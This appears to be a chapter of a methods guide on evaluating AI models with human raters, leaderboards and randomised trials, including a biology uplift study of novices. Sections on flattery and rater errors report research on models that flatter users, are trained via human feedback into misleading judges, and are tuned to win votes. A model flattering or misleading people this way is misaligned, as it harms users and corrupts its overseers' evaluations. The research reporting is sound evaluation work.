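Tests for group differences can mislead when there are many ratings but few raters. After quality checks, the 350-conversation dataset had 22 Latine and 25 White raters, who gave 7,700 and 8,750 overall verdicts. If about 30% of the verdicts were "unsafe" and an analyst treated them all as independent, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be 1.4 percentage points. But if the rate at which individual raters say "unsafe" has a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is 8.6 points, and a gap of 5 points could easily be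 due to which 47 people happened to take part.

Multilevel models address this by separating variation between groups from variation between the people within them. *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita and colleagues, cites a 2023 paper by Homan and colleagues that used such models to study how demographics affect safety ratings, and a framework by Prabhakaran and colleagues for analysing differences between subgroups of raters. A simple alternative is to shuffle the group labels among the raters thousands of times. If shuffling often produces a gap between groups as large as the real one, the data are weak evidence that the groups differ.

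Aroyo and colleagues had to judge which disagreement was genuine when they checked the quality of the ratings. They removed 19 of the 123 raters, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This seems reasonable, since experts had rated more than 40% of the conversations as benign and about 20% as extremely harmful. But a strict filter could also remove a careful rater who finds almost everything acceptable.

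### Majority labels and the full distribution

Most datasets reduce several ratings of an item to the most common one. This helps developers, who often have to decide whether to block a response, because a majority label gives a clear verdict that a few careless raters are unlikely to change. It also makes sense when a question has a correct answer. If seven of ten people say that a dose of medicine is safe and three disagree, the disagreement reflects error rather than a difference in perspective.

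The main argument against majority labels is that they discard information about how divided the raters were. If 51 of 100 raters call an answer harmless, it gets the same label as an answer that 99 of them call harmless. A majority label can also conceal a consistent objection from a small group. Suppose 15 of 100 raters belong to the group that a joke is about. If 13 of those 15 and 10 of the other 85 find it harmful, only 23% object and the joke is labelled harmless.

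Publishing the 23% would be better than publishing only the label, but it wouldn't show who objected. The same percentage could come from a joke that mildly annoys some people in every group. Researchers therefore need to keep the individual ratings with some information about each rater, while protecting raters' privacy.

Someone still has to decide what to do about the joke, because the data can't settle how much weight the 15 people should have. One option is to flag an answer if enough people in any group object, but this produces many false alarms when groups are small. Suppose there are 12 groups of five raters, each rater has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless answer, and two objections within a group are enough to flag it. Each group then has an 8% chance of flagging the answer, and there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A team that wants to protect small groups has to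 recruit more people from them.

### Training and calibrating raters

Researchers can reduce disagreement by training raters through calibration, in which raters judge the same practice items, compare their answers with an agreed key and discuss the differences. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of technical research, 32 annotators had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test before coding papers. All passed, and pairs of annotators then agreed on 90% of the main codes, with a kappa of 0.87. The survey had no untrained group for comparison, and the annotators already had relevant backgrounds, so it is unclear how much of this agreement came from calibration.

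Calibration helps most when raters understand the material but apply different standards. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team judged, among other things, whether scientific questions had been "substantially resolved". They agreed only 41–44% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to instructions that didn't specify how sceptical to be. More raters would have made the average more stable, but it would still have mixed different standards. A clearer definition and some examples would probably have helped more.

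Calibration can teach raters to ignore harms that the instructions left out. Suppose the instructions define bias as an explicit insult, and a response contains a stereotype but no insult. Before calibration, a few raters recognise the stereotype and mark the response as biased. After calibration, every rater marks it as unbiased, so kappa rises even though the evaluation now misses the stereotype.

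A qualifying test can have the same effect by excluding people. If the pass mark is 95% and members of one community disagree with the developer's answer key on 10 of 100 items, they score at most 90% and can't take part. One remedy is to use only items with clear answers in the test, such as whether the chatbot gave a phone number.

Researchers can measure the effect of training by giving it to a random half of the raters. Suppose training raises alpha from 0.35 to 0.70 but lowers the share of dialogues that raters call harmful from 25% to 15%. The researchers should then read the dialogues whose verdicts changed to see whether training removed false alarms or real complaints. They can also ask trained raters whether anything bothered them that the instructions didn't cover.

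Agreement is meaningful only if raters answer independently. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports perfect agreement (kappa = 1.00) for 15 free-text fields, but it explains that annotators had entered a consensus text and rightly doesn't present the result as evidence of reliability. For the same reason, raters should hold calibration discussions either before the main rating or after they have recorded their first answers.

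### Whether human evaluations can be repeated

High agreement within a study doesn't guarantee that another team would get the same result. In the ReproHum project, many partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations from language research to identify poor practices and track reproducibility over time, according to *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), which reports the repeat of a study on fact-checking explanations.

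Even setting up a repeat study can be difficult. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Belz and colleagues on why it was impossible to assess how reproducible earlier human evaluations were. The obstacles listed in that paper include unresponsive authors and experimental flaws. Suitable raters can also be scarce. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), another ReproHum paper, repeated a study of a translation error detector. The original study covered English–Chinese and English–German, but the repeat covered only English–German because the team couldn't find enough skilled raters for English–Chinese.

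Ratings can be highly repeatable when the task is simple and the instructions are clear. Wong and Paritosh repeated the WordSim-353 study twice on Mechanical Turk, almost 20 years after the original and with different raters. Between the two new runs, single ratings had a reliability of 0.57, while averages over 13 raters had a reliability of 0.94. Judging how similar two words are is much easier than judging whether a long conversation is harmful, so this result may not generalize to safety ratings.

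To judge whether two studies found the same result, it is better to compare their estimates and margins of error than to ask whether both were statistically significant. Suppose 61 of 100 raters prefer chatbot A in the first study, which is significant, and 55 of 100 prefer it in the second, which isn't. These results are compatible, because they differ by 6 points and the margin of error on that difference is about 14. Even if the true preference were exactly 61%, a repeat of this size would reach significance only about half the time.

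## When lay raters agree and are still wrong

A repeat study can give the same wrong result as the first. Kappa and repeat studies reveal errors that vary from rater to rater, but to find an error that most raters share, researchers need another source for the right answer.

### What raters reward

Raters can't check what they don't know, so they tend to judge an answer by how fluent, long, confident or flattering it is. Among human writers, these qualities may be useful signs of knowledge, because people who know a subject can usually say more about it, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

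In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues asked untrained people whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. Participants did no better than chance with text from GPT-3, a 2020 model. Brief training with instructions or examples raised accuracy to 55% at best, and the gain wasn't statistically significant across the three kinds of text.

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Preferring a long answer with a small error to a very short one can be reasonable, but a grammatical mistake does much less harm than a false statement. Wu and Aji then collected separate ratings for accuracy and other qualities, which improved the language models'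 judgements, especially on accuracy, but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers'. The crowd workers may have lacked the knowledge to judge accuracy, which a separate question wouldn't give them.

Developers also train models on human ratings, which can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

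Raters' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people to answer yes/no reasoning questions and estimate how likely they were to be right. On average, people overestimated their accuracy by only about 4 points. Some then saw a language model's answer and could revise their own. This raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose even more, which roughly doubled their overconfidence. When they also saw how confident the model was, their overconfidence nearly tripled, with no significant further gain in accuracy. A team that keeps only the verdicts its raters feel sure about may be keeping those where the model was most persuasive.

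### Flattery

People may also give high ratings to an assistant that is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. They found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

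In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an assistant that endorsed the user's actions or to one that didn't. The table shows how the endorsing assistant changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Difference with the flattering assistant |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
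| Trust in the assistant's ability | +0.43 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

A developer who looked only at the first three rows would release the flattering assistant.

The last two rows less clearly describe a harm. Nobody established who was in the wrong in these conflicts, and according to the 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants may have been right to feel more justified. The experiment also had no neutral assistant, so the disapproving one may have caused part of the difference by making people doubt themselves.

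Two other experiments, with 1,605 people, partly answer the first objection. Participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, and flattery had even larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People rated the supposed AI lower but were influenced just as much.

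### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people eventually notice that an assistant keeps making mistakes. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and got about half of them right in the first two experiments. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

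The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison. For the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong, and a random half of the participants learned the correct answer to each. On the fifth, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the participant was very sure of. The table shows how often it changed the minds of participants who had a full conversation with it.

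| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants didn't | 38% | 48% |

Participants who didn't learn the correct answers trusted a consistently wrong assistant about as much as a consistently right one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Raters usually don't learn the correct answers either, so judging hundreds of a chatbot's answers may not teach them that it is unreliable. Feedback helped participants distrust a bad assistant, but it also seems to have made them accept an error from one that had been reliable.

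A survey at the end would have revealed only part of the problem. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had been wrong. The average rating was 3.0 for the assistant that had been right on the first four questions, and 4.0 for both the one that had been right half the time and the one that had always been wrong.

Knowledge of the subject gives some protection against being talked out of a correct answer. Jones and colleagues fitted a model to all four experiments and estimated that an assistant had an 82% chance of succeeding when the person was 50% sure of the answer, and a 60% chance when the person was 90% sure. Assistants were also more likely to succeed when their first message contained flattery, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't tell whether it was the cause.

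These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers told the assistants to be as persuasive as possible and chose questions that people often get wrong. On the fifth question, conversations changed 42% of minds, while a one-line hint with no argument changed only 17%. Raters who only read answers may therefore be harder to mislead than people who chat, though most of the answers they read do contain arguments.

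### Preference leaderboards

A preference leaderboard ranks models by votes from the public. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which takes account of how strong each opponent is. The difference between two scores gives a chance of winning:

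> chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

A leaderboard vote records which answer a visitor liked better. Hiding the models' names reduces the influence of brands, but nobody checks whether the winning answer is true, and people often ask about things they don't know. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that these leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. That conclusion seems too sweeping, because visitors can often tell whether a joke is funny or a piece of code runs, but it is a fair description of votes on medical questions.

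In 2024, LMSYS, which then ran the site, reported in *Does style matter?* that the ranking changed when it controlled for length and formatting. The method estimates how much style affects votes in general and removes that effect from each model's score. If chatbot A wins 60% of its votes against chatbot B, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If A's answers are 200 words longer, and that extra length alone multiplies the odds by 1.35, the adjusted odds are 1.5 / 1.35, or about 1.11 to 1. A would then win about 53% of votes against equally long answers.

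*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied the same idea to a benchmark with an automatic judge, and the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended Chatbot Arena's adjustment to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

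Such adjustments can remove too much. If A's answers are longer because they include necessary warnings, the adjustment penalises A for being more useful. The operators caution that the sentiment analysis is observational and that tone may be related to quality in ways they haven't measured. The adjustments can also remove too little, since a false answer can win votes against a true one of the same length and format.

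Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million comparisons and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will be too high because it probably reflects some luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

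LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the size of that gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

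LMArena is right about the simulation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes its result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. But the effect of luck isn't negligible. The two identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, and with margins that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which is enough to overtake several models. Both sides also have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

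New votes remove the luck, but a company that tests 27 versions will still choose the one that voters like best, which may not be the most accurate. This testing helps companies find their best models, as LMArena argues, only if votes measure what users need. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's admission that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In a separate post, he complains that LMArena's first response to the paper ignored the incentive to submit many versions and hide the low scores.

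Arena, as the site is now called, has since tightened its rules. Under a policy updated in April 2026, developers must confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release, and Arena removes the model if the public version differs. This makes it harder to enter a special version for voters, but a company can still train the public version to please them.

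### Correcting lay ratings with an expert subsample

Experts rarely have time to judge every answer, but they can check a random subsample without seeing the lay verdicts. This gives two figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that lay raters marked as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that they marked as harmless. Researchers can use these to correct the overall rate:

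> corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose lay raters with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% mark 20% of 1,000 answers as harmful. The corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), which is 0.10 / 0.60, or 16.7%. Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

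In this example, about 167 answers are harmful. Lay raters flag 200 answers, of which 117 are harmful and 83 are harmless, and they miss the other 50 harmful ones. The observed rate is only about 3 points too high because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Correcting the rate doesn't show which 83 answers the raters flagged by mistake. The uncorrected rate also looks more certain than it is, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.5% to 22.5% that excludes the true rate.

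The correction assumes the experts are right, which is often doubtful. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, for example, only one expert in five noticed the false belief about skin thickness. The correction also assumes lay raters do better than chance, meaning their sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If harm is rare, the formula can give a negative rate. With the same raters and an observed rate of 8%, it gives about −3%, which probably means the true rate is close to zero or the estimated specificity is slightly too low.

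Finally, the correction requires lay raters to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the answers experts checked as on the answers whose harm rate is being estimated. These figures may change when a developer releases a new model. Suppose the new model is exactly as harmful as the old one but more persuasive, so that sensitivity falls from 70% to 50%. Lay raters would now flag 16.7% of its answers. A team that reused the old figures would calculate a corrected rate of 11.1% and report that harm had fallen by a third, when only the raters' ability to detect it had changed. Experts therefore need to check some of each new model's answers.

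If the experts check a random part of the same batch, the rates of harm they find in flagged and unflagged answers can be combined into a more precise estimate. In the example, these rates would be about 58% and 6%. Weighting them by the shares of flagged and unflagged answers, 20% and 80%, gives 16.7% again. With 200 expert checks, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, compared with about 7 for the formula. The formula is more useful when the sensitivity and specificity come from a different batch of answers by the same model.

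The 200 expert judgements alone would have a margin of about 5 points. The 1,000 lay ratings therefore add about as much precision as 67 more expert judgements. If an expert judgement costs less than 15 times as much as a lay one, the team should probably pay for more expert judgements instead.

### When lay opinion is the outcome

Some lay ratings need no correction, because the raters' opinion is what the researchers want to measure. If 20% of a representative sample say that a joke offended them, and a panel of experts had predicted 10%, the experts were wrong. The same applies when researchers ask patients whether they found an explanation clear or would trust a chatbot with a health question. The main risks are then that the sample doesn't represent the people concerned or that participants don't answer honestly.

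Researchers still have to limit their claims to what people can report about themselves. Participants in the flattery experiments were the best source on whether they trusted the assistant, but not on whether it deserved their trust. Raters can also report more reliably whether a joke offended them than whether it would offend someone else.

A question such as "Is this answer harmful?" often mixes the two kinds of judgement. An answer about a weight-loss drug might both insult the reader and give the wrong dose. It is better to ask readers whether they felt insulted and a pharmacist whether the dose is right, and to report the two results separately.

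## Randomising people to use a model or go without it

Finding out whether people make better decisions with a chatbot than without it requires a randomised trial, because neither lay raters nor experts can tell by reading its answers. Most of the procedure used in medical trials also works for chatbots. The main exception is that participants always know whether they are using one.

Active Site's laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 is a good example because the researchers published almost every step. One of them explains the motive in a post for METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

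*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The control arm had the internet. The other arm also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

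### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a trial by publishing its main outcome and planned analysis before they see any results. Otherwise they could try several outcomes and report whichever looked best. Besides their main outcome, Hong and colleagues had four secondary ones, each measuring success on a single task. If the models made no difference and the four results were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The team didn't adjust for this, arguing that each task is a distinct skill. That is reasonable if a reader cares about one particular task, but not if they pick out the best of the four results. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level, 0.5%, for new claims in general.

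Hong and colleagues registered the design before participants started, and a detailed analysis plan later, while the analysts still didn't know who was in which arm. This blinding mattered because the team changed its plan, which would look suspicious if the researchers had known which arm would benefit. So few people had finished the core tasks that the team replaced the original statistical test with one that works for small counts. After the last session, the team also lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level, because the small amounts of material it had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, which is another reason to want such safeguards.

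The team also decided in advance to test only for improvement. A one-sided test like this needs less evidence to detect a benefit than the usual two-sided test, but it can't detect harm. That is acceptable when the worry is that a model will help attackers, because hindering them wouldn't be a problem. It would be a bad choice for a health chatbot, because people in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition less often with a chatbot than without one.

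### Randomisation and concealment

Most trials randomise individual people. Researchers could instead randomise tasks, so that each person does some with the chatbot and some without, but what someone learns from the chatbot on one task may help with the next. When participants work together, those with the chatbot may pass its answers on to those without it. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole teams, classrooms or clinics, but this makes the estimates less precise because members of a team tend to resemble each other. With 20 teams of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, 200 people provide about as much information as 138 independent ones.

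Hong and colleagues randomised individuals but kept the two arms in separate rooms. This made it harder to share answers between arms, but a fault in one room's equipment could affect one arm and not the other. Having the arms swap rooms halfway through would reduce that risk.

Even a fair draw can produce unequal groups. In this trial, 15 people in the model arm had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 7 in the control arm. This difference could easily have arisen by chance, but it may have slightly favoured the models, although the arms had similar experience of biology. To prevent such imbalances, Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring skill with AI and knowledge of the subject before the draw, and stratifying by both. Hong and colleagues stratified only by whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, to ensure there was enough laboratory space. They also waited until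 the fifth session to give their baseline questionnaires. By then, participants in the model arm had been using the models for several days, so their answers about how useful AI is may have reflected that experience.

Researchers should also conceal upcoming assignments from whoever enrols the participants. A recruiter who knows that the next place is in the chatbot arm might save it for a promising applicant. Hong and colleagues prevented this by enrolling everyone first and then randomising them in a single batch. An independent statistician made the draw using random numbers that NIST publishes at fixed times. The team had announced in advance which numbers it would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until the groups looked right.

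### Blinding and expectation effects

Participants know which arm they are in, but the people who assess their work can be kept from knowing. Hong and colleagues gave each participant a secret code to put on samples. Two coordinators, who knew the assignments but took no part in scoring or analysis, collected the samples. The assessors received them in batches that mixed the two arms, and for most outcomes they relied on instrument readings, which left little room for opinion.

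Written work is harder to blind. Kelly and colleagues suggest removing identifying data and shuffling the order, but an assessor may still recognise a chatbot's style. Researchers can check the blinding by asking assessors to guess which arm each piece came from. If they guess correctly for about 80 of 100 pieces, the blinding has failed, and their scores may partly reflect their opinion of AI. Outcomes with a fixed correct answer, such as whether to call an ambulance, mostly avoid this problem.

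Blinding the assessors doesn't stop participants' expectations from affecting how hard they work. People with a chatbot may try harder because they think the researchers expect them to do well, or less hard because they assume the chatbot will do the work. People without one may get discouraged or set out to prove that they don't need it. These effects could make a chatbot look better or worse than it is.

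Kelly and colleagues recommend giving the control arm a screen with the same layout and the AI features disabled. This removes differences in the interface, but people in the control arm will still notice that they have no AI. Researchers can at least measure effort, for example by logging how long people actively work. In Active Site's trial, the two arms reported similar effort and frustration, so there is no sign that either arm gave up.

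Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without the models became more confident that the models would have helped them, while participants with the models became less confident that the models had helped. Surveying the control arm would therefore have been a poor substitute for running the trial.

Training can also bias the comparison. If only the chatbot arm gets a lesson in using AI, the trial measures the combined effect of access and training. Hong and colleagues gave all participants the same four-hour lesson before randomising them.

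### Contamination

Contamination, meaning AI use by people assigned to go without it, usually makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. Hong and colleagues had participants work on laptops and phones that the study provided, and blocked all known AI tools on them, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants could read online forums but not post in them, and the team blocked email and messaging. The team also told participants not to study the tasks at home. However, the sessions took up only 20 hours a week, and the team could not block AI tools on participants' own phones the rest of the time.

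The researchers asked participants in the control arm about their AI use when they finished or left the study. Of the 76 people, 65 said they had never used AI during the study, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI didn't change the conclusions.

More people in Active Site's control arm may have used AI than the four who admitted it. In the crowd-work study by Veselovsky and colleagues, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. If Active Site's participants admitted use at the same rate, about 11 people in the control arm, or 14%, used AI. Even if all 11 had received the full benefit of the models, a true effect of 10 percentage points would still have appeared as about 8.6. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the result on the core tasks.

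It could be a bigger problem in online trials, where researchers don't control the device. Kelly and colleagues recommend monitoring use with browser extensions, activity logs or screen recordings. Monitoring gives better evidence than a questionnaire, but some people may refuse to take part.

### Dropouts

In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 participants (12 in the control arm and 13 in the model arm) left early or missed more than four sessions. This is a small loss for an eight-week study, and the hourly pay and completion bonus probably helped. The researchers kept these people in their original arms and counted any task they hadn't finished as a failure.

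That rule suits a study of misuse, because someone who gives up halfway hasn't produced anything dangerous. It is less suitable for a study of a health chatbot, because if the illness were real, a participant who closed the survey without answering would still have to decide whether to go to hospital.

When researchers don't know what the missing participants would have done, they can check how much those missing outcomes could change the result. Suppose a chatbot trial has 100 people per arm and ten drop out of each. Of those who remain, 45 in the chatbot arm and 36 in the control arm choose correctly.

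- If all the missing people would have been wrong, the effect is 45% − 36%, or 9 points.
- If only those missing from the control arm would have been right, the effect is 45% − 46%, or −1 point.
- If only those missing from the chatbot arm would have been right, the effect is 55% − 36%, or 19 points.

The last two cases are extreme, but they show that losing a tenth of the participants in each arm can create almost as much uncertainty as chance does in a trial of this size, where the margin of error is about 13 points.

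### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

An intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of assignment by comparing all participants by assigned arm, regardless of what they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis includes only people who followed the protocol. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants had to use the assigned tools at least once and either attend at least 35 sessions or finish all five tasks early. A committee that didn't know the assignments decided who qualified.

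The choice of analysis affected the results for cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing. In the intention-to-treat analysis, 68.8% of the model arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who followed the protocol, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Both rates rose because most of the people left out had failed the task. The larger gap may be a better estimate of the model's effect for people who persist. But the people who stayed in one arm may have differed from those who stayed in the other, even though almost equal numbers stayed in each.

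An invented trial shows how selecting people by what they did can mislead. In each arm of 100 people, 10 would use a chatbot whatever the researchers told them, 20 would never use one, and 70 would do as they were told. The 10 who always use a chatbot are skilled and succeed 60% of the time. The 20 who never use one succeed 30% of the time. The other 70 succeed 40% of the time without a chatbot and 45.7% of the time with one, so its true effect on them is 5.7 percentage points.

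| Analysis | People compared | Success rates | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | All 100 in each arm | 44.0% and 40.0% | 4.0 points |
| Per-protocol | 80 users in the chatbot arm and 90 non-users in the control arm | 47.5% and 37.8% | 9.7 points |
| By actual use | 90 users and 110 non-users from both arms | 48.9% and 36.4% | 12.5 points |

The last two estimates are too high because they give the chatbot credit for the enthusiasts' skill. Researchers can recover the correct figure by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the arms:

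> effect on people whose use the assignment changed = 4 / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5.7 points

Assignment changed the behaviour of only 70 in every 100 people, so those 70 must account for the entire 4-point difference. Statisticians call the effect on those 70 people the complier average causal effect. Calculating it this way requires assuming that nobody does the opposite of what they are told, and that assignment affects success only through use of the chatbot. The second assumption would fail if people in the control arm became discouraged when they learned that they had to work without the chatbot.

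The correction doesn't add any evidence. If the 4-point effect has a confidence interval from −1 to 9, the corrected effect has one from about −1.4 to 12.9, which also includes zero. Kelly and colleagues recommend using intention-to-treat for the main analysis and the corrected figure as a check. The corrected figure applies only to the 70 people who did as they were told. In a study of misuse, the 10 enthusiasts may be the most relevant group, but they used a chatbot in both arms, so the trial doesn't measure how much it helped them.

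### The Active Site results

The table shows the share of each arm that completed each task and reached its milestone. The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| | Success: internet only | Success: with models | Milestone: internet only | Milestone: with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.3% |
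| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.9 points worse with the models to 6.9 points better. This is good evidence that the models didn't enable a large share of novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, but not that they had no effect. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

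There were also signs of partial benefit. People with the models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (counting those who never succeeded as taking the whole study period) and needed fewer attempts. They did better on three of the four milestones. On the fourth, virus production, ten people in each arm reached the milestone. In the model arm, 14 people succeeded at the virus production task even though only ten reached its milestone, probably because the researchers had lowered the pass mark for success on this task.

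Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, more people completed the step in the model arm than in the other arm. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes a positive trend. The steps aren't independent, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead tends to reappear at every later step. When the researchers analysed how far each person got, they estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped people progress. This is moderate evidence that models help novices get started and move forward, but it doesn't show that more of them will finish.

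The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which lets the results for each task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 86% probability that it is above 1.

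This estimate deserves less weight than the planned analyses because the researchers chose the method after seeing the data. It also depends on how similar the tasks are. More than three quarters of the successes came from pipetting and cell culture, so the estimates for the harder tasks depend heavily on results from the easier ones. For the core tasks, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the combined model estimated it at 1.32.

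Wrong answers explain some of the disappointing results. In molecular cloning, people with the models requested their first materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, is quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to Homeland Security Newswire, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the transcripts, also found frequent incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge wasn't the only obstacle. If so, more accurate models might help novices more, even if they are no better at teaching manual skills.

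### Sample size

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. The number needed in each arm depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

> people per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 7.85 in the formula gives a trial 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues wanted 90% power with a one-sided test, which changes the number to 8.56. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. The formula gives 72 people per arm, and the slightly different version they used gives about 75.

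They assumed that 53% of the control arm would succeed at cell culture, close to the actual 55%. But they expected 58.5% to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, and only 18% and 12% did. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In a companion survey, subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record predicted that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the model arm would complete the core tasks.

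The success rate in the control group was 6.6%. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12.4%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). The following sample sizes are for 80% power and a two-sided test.

| Success without models | Success with models | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% (the researchers' assumption) | 66 |
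| 12.0% | 27.0% (the forecast) | 106 |
| 6.6% | 33.0% (five times as high) | 32 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (twice as high) | 317 |
| 6.6% | 9.4% (1.4 times as high) | about 1,500 |

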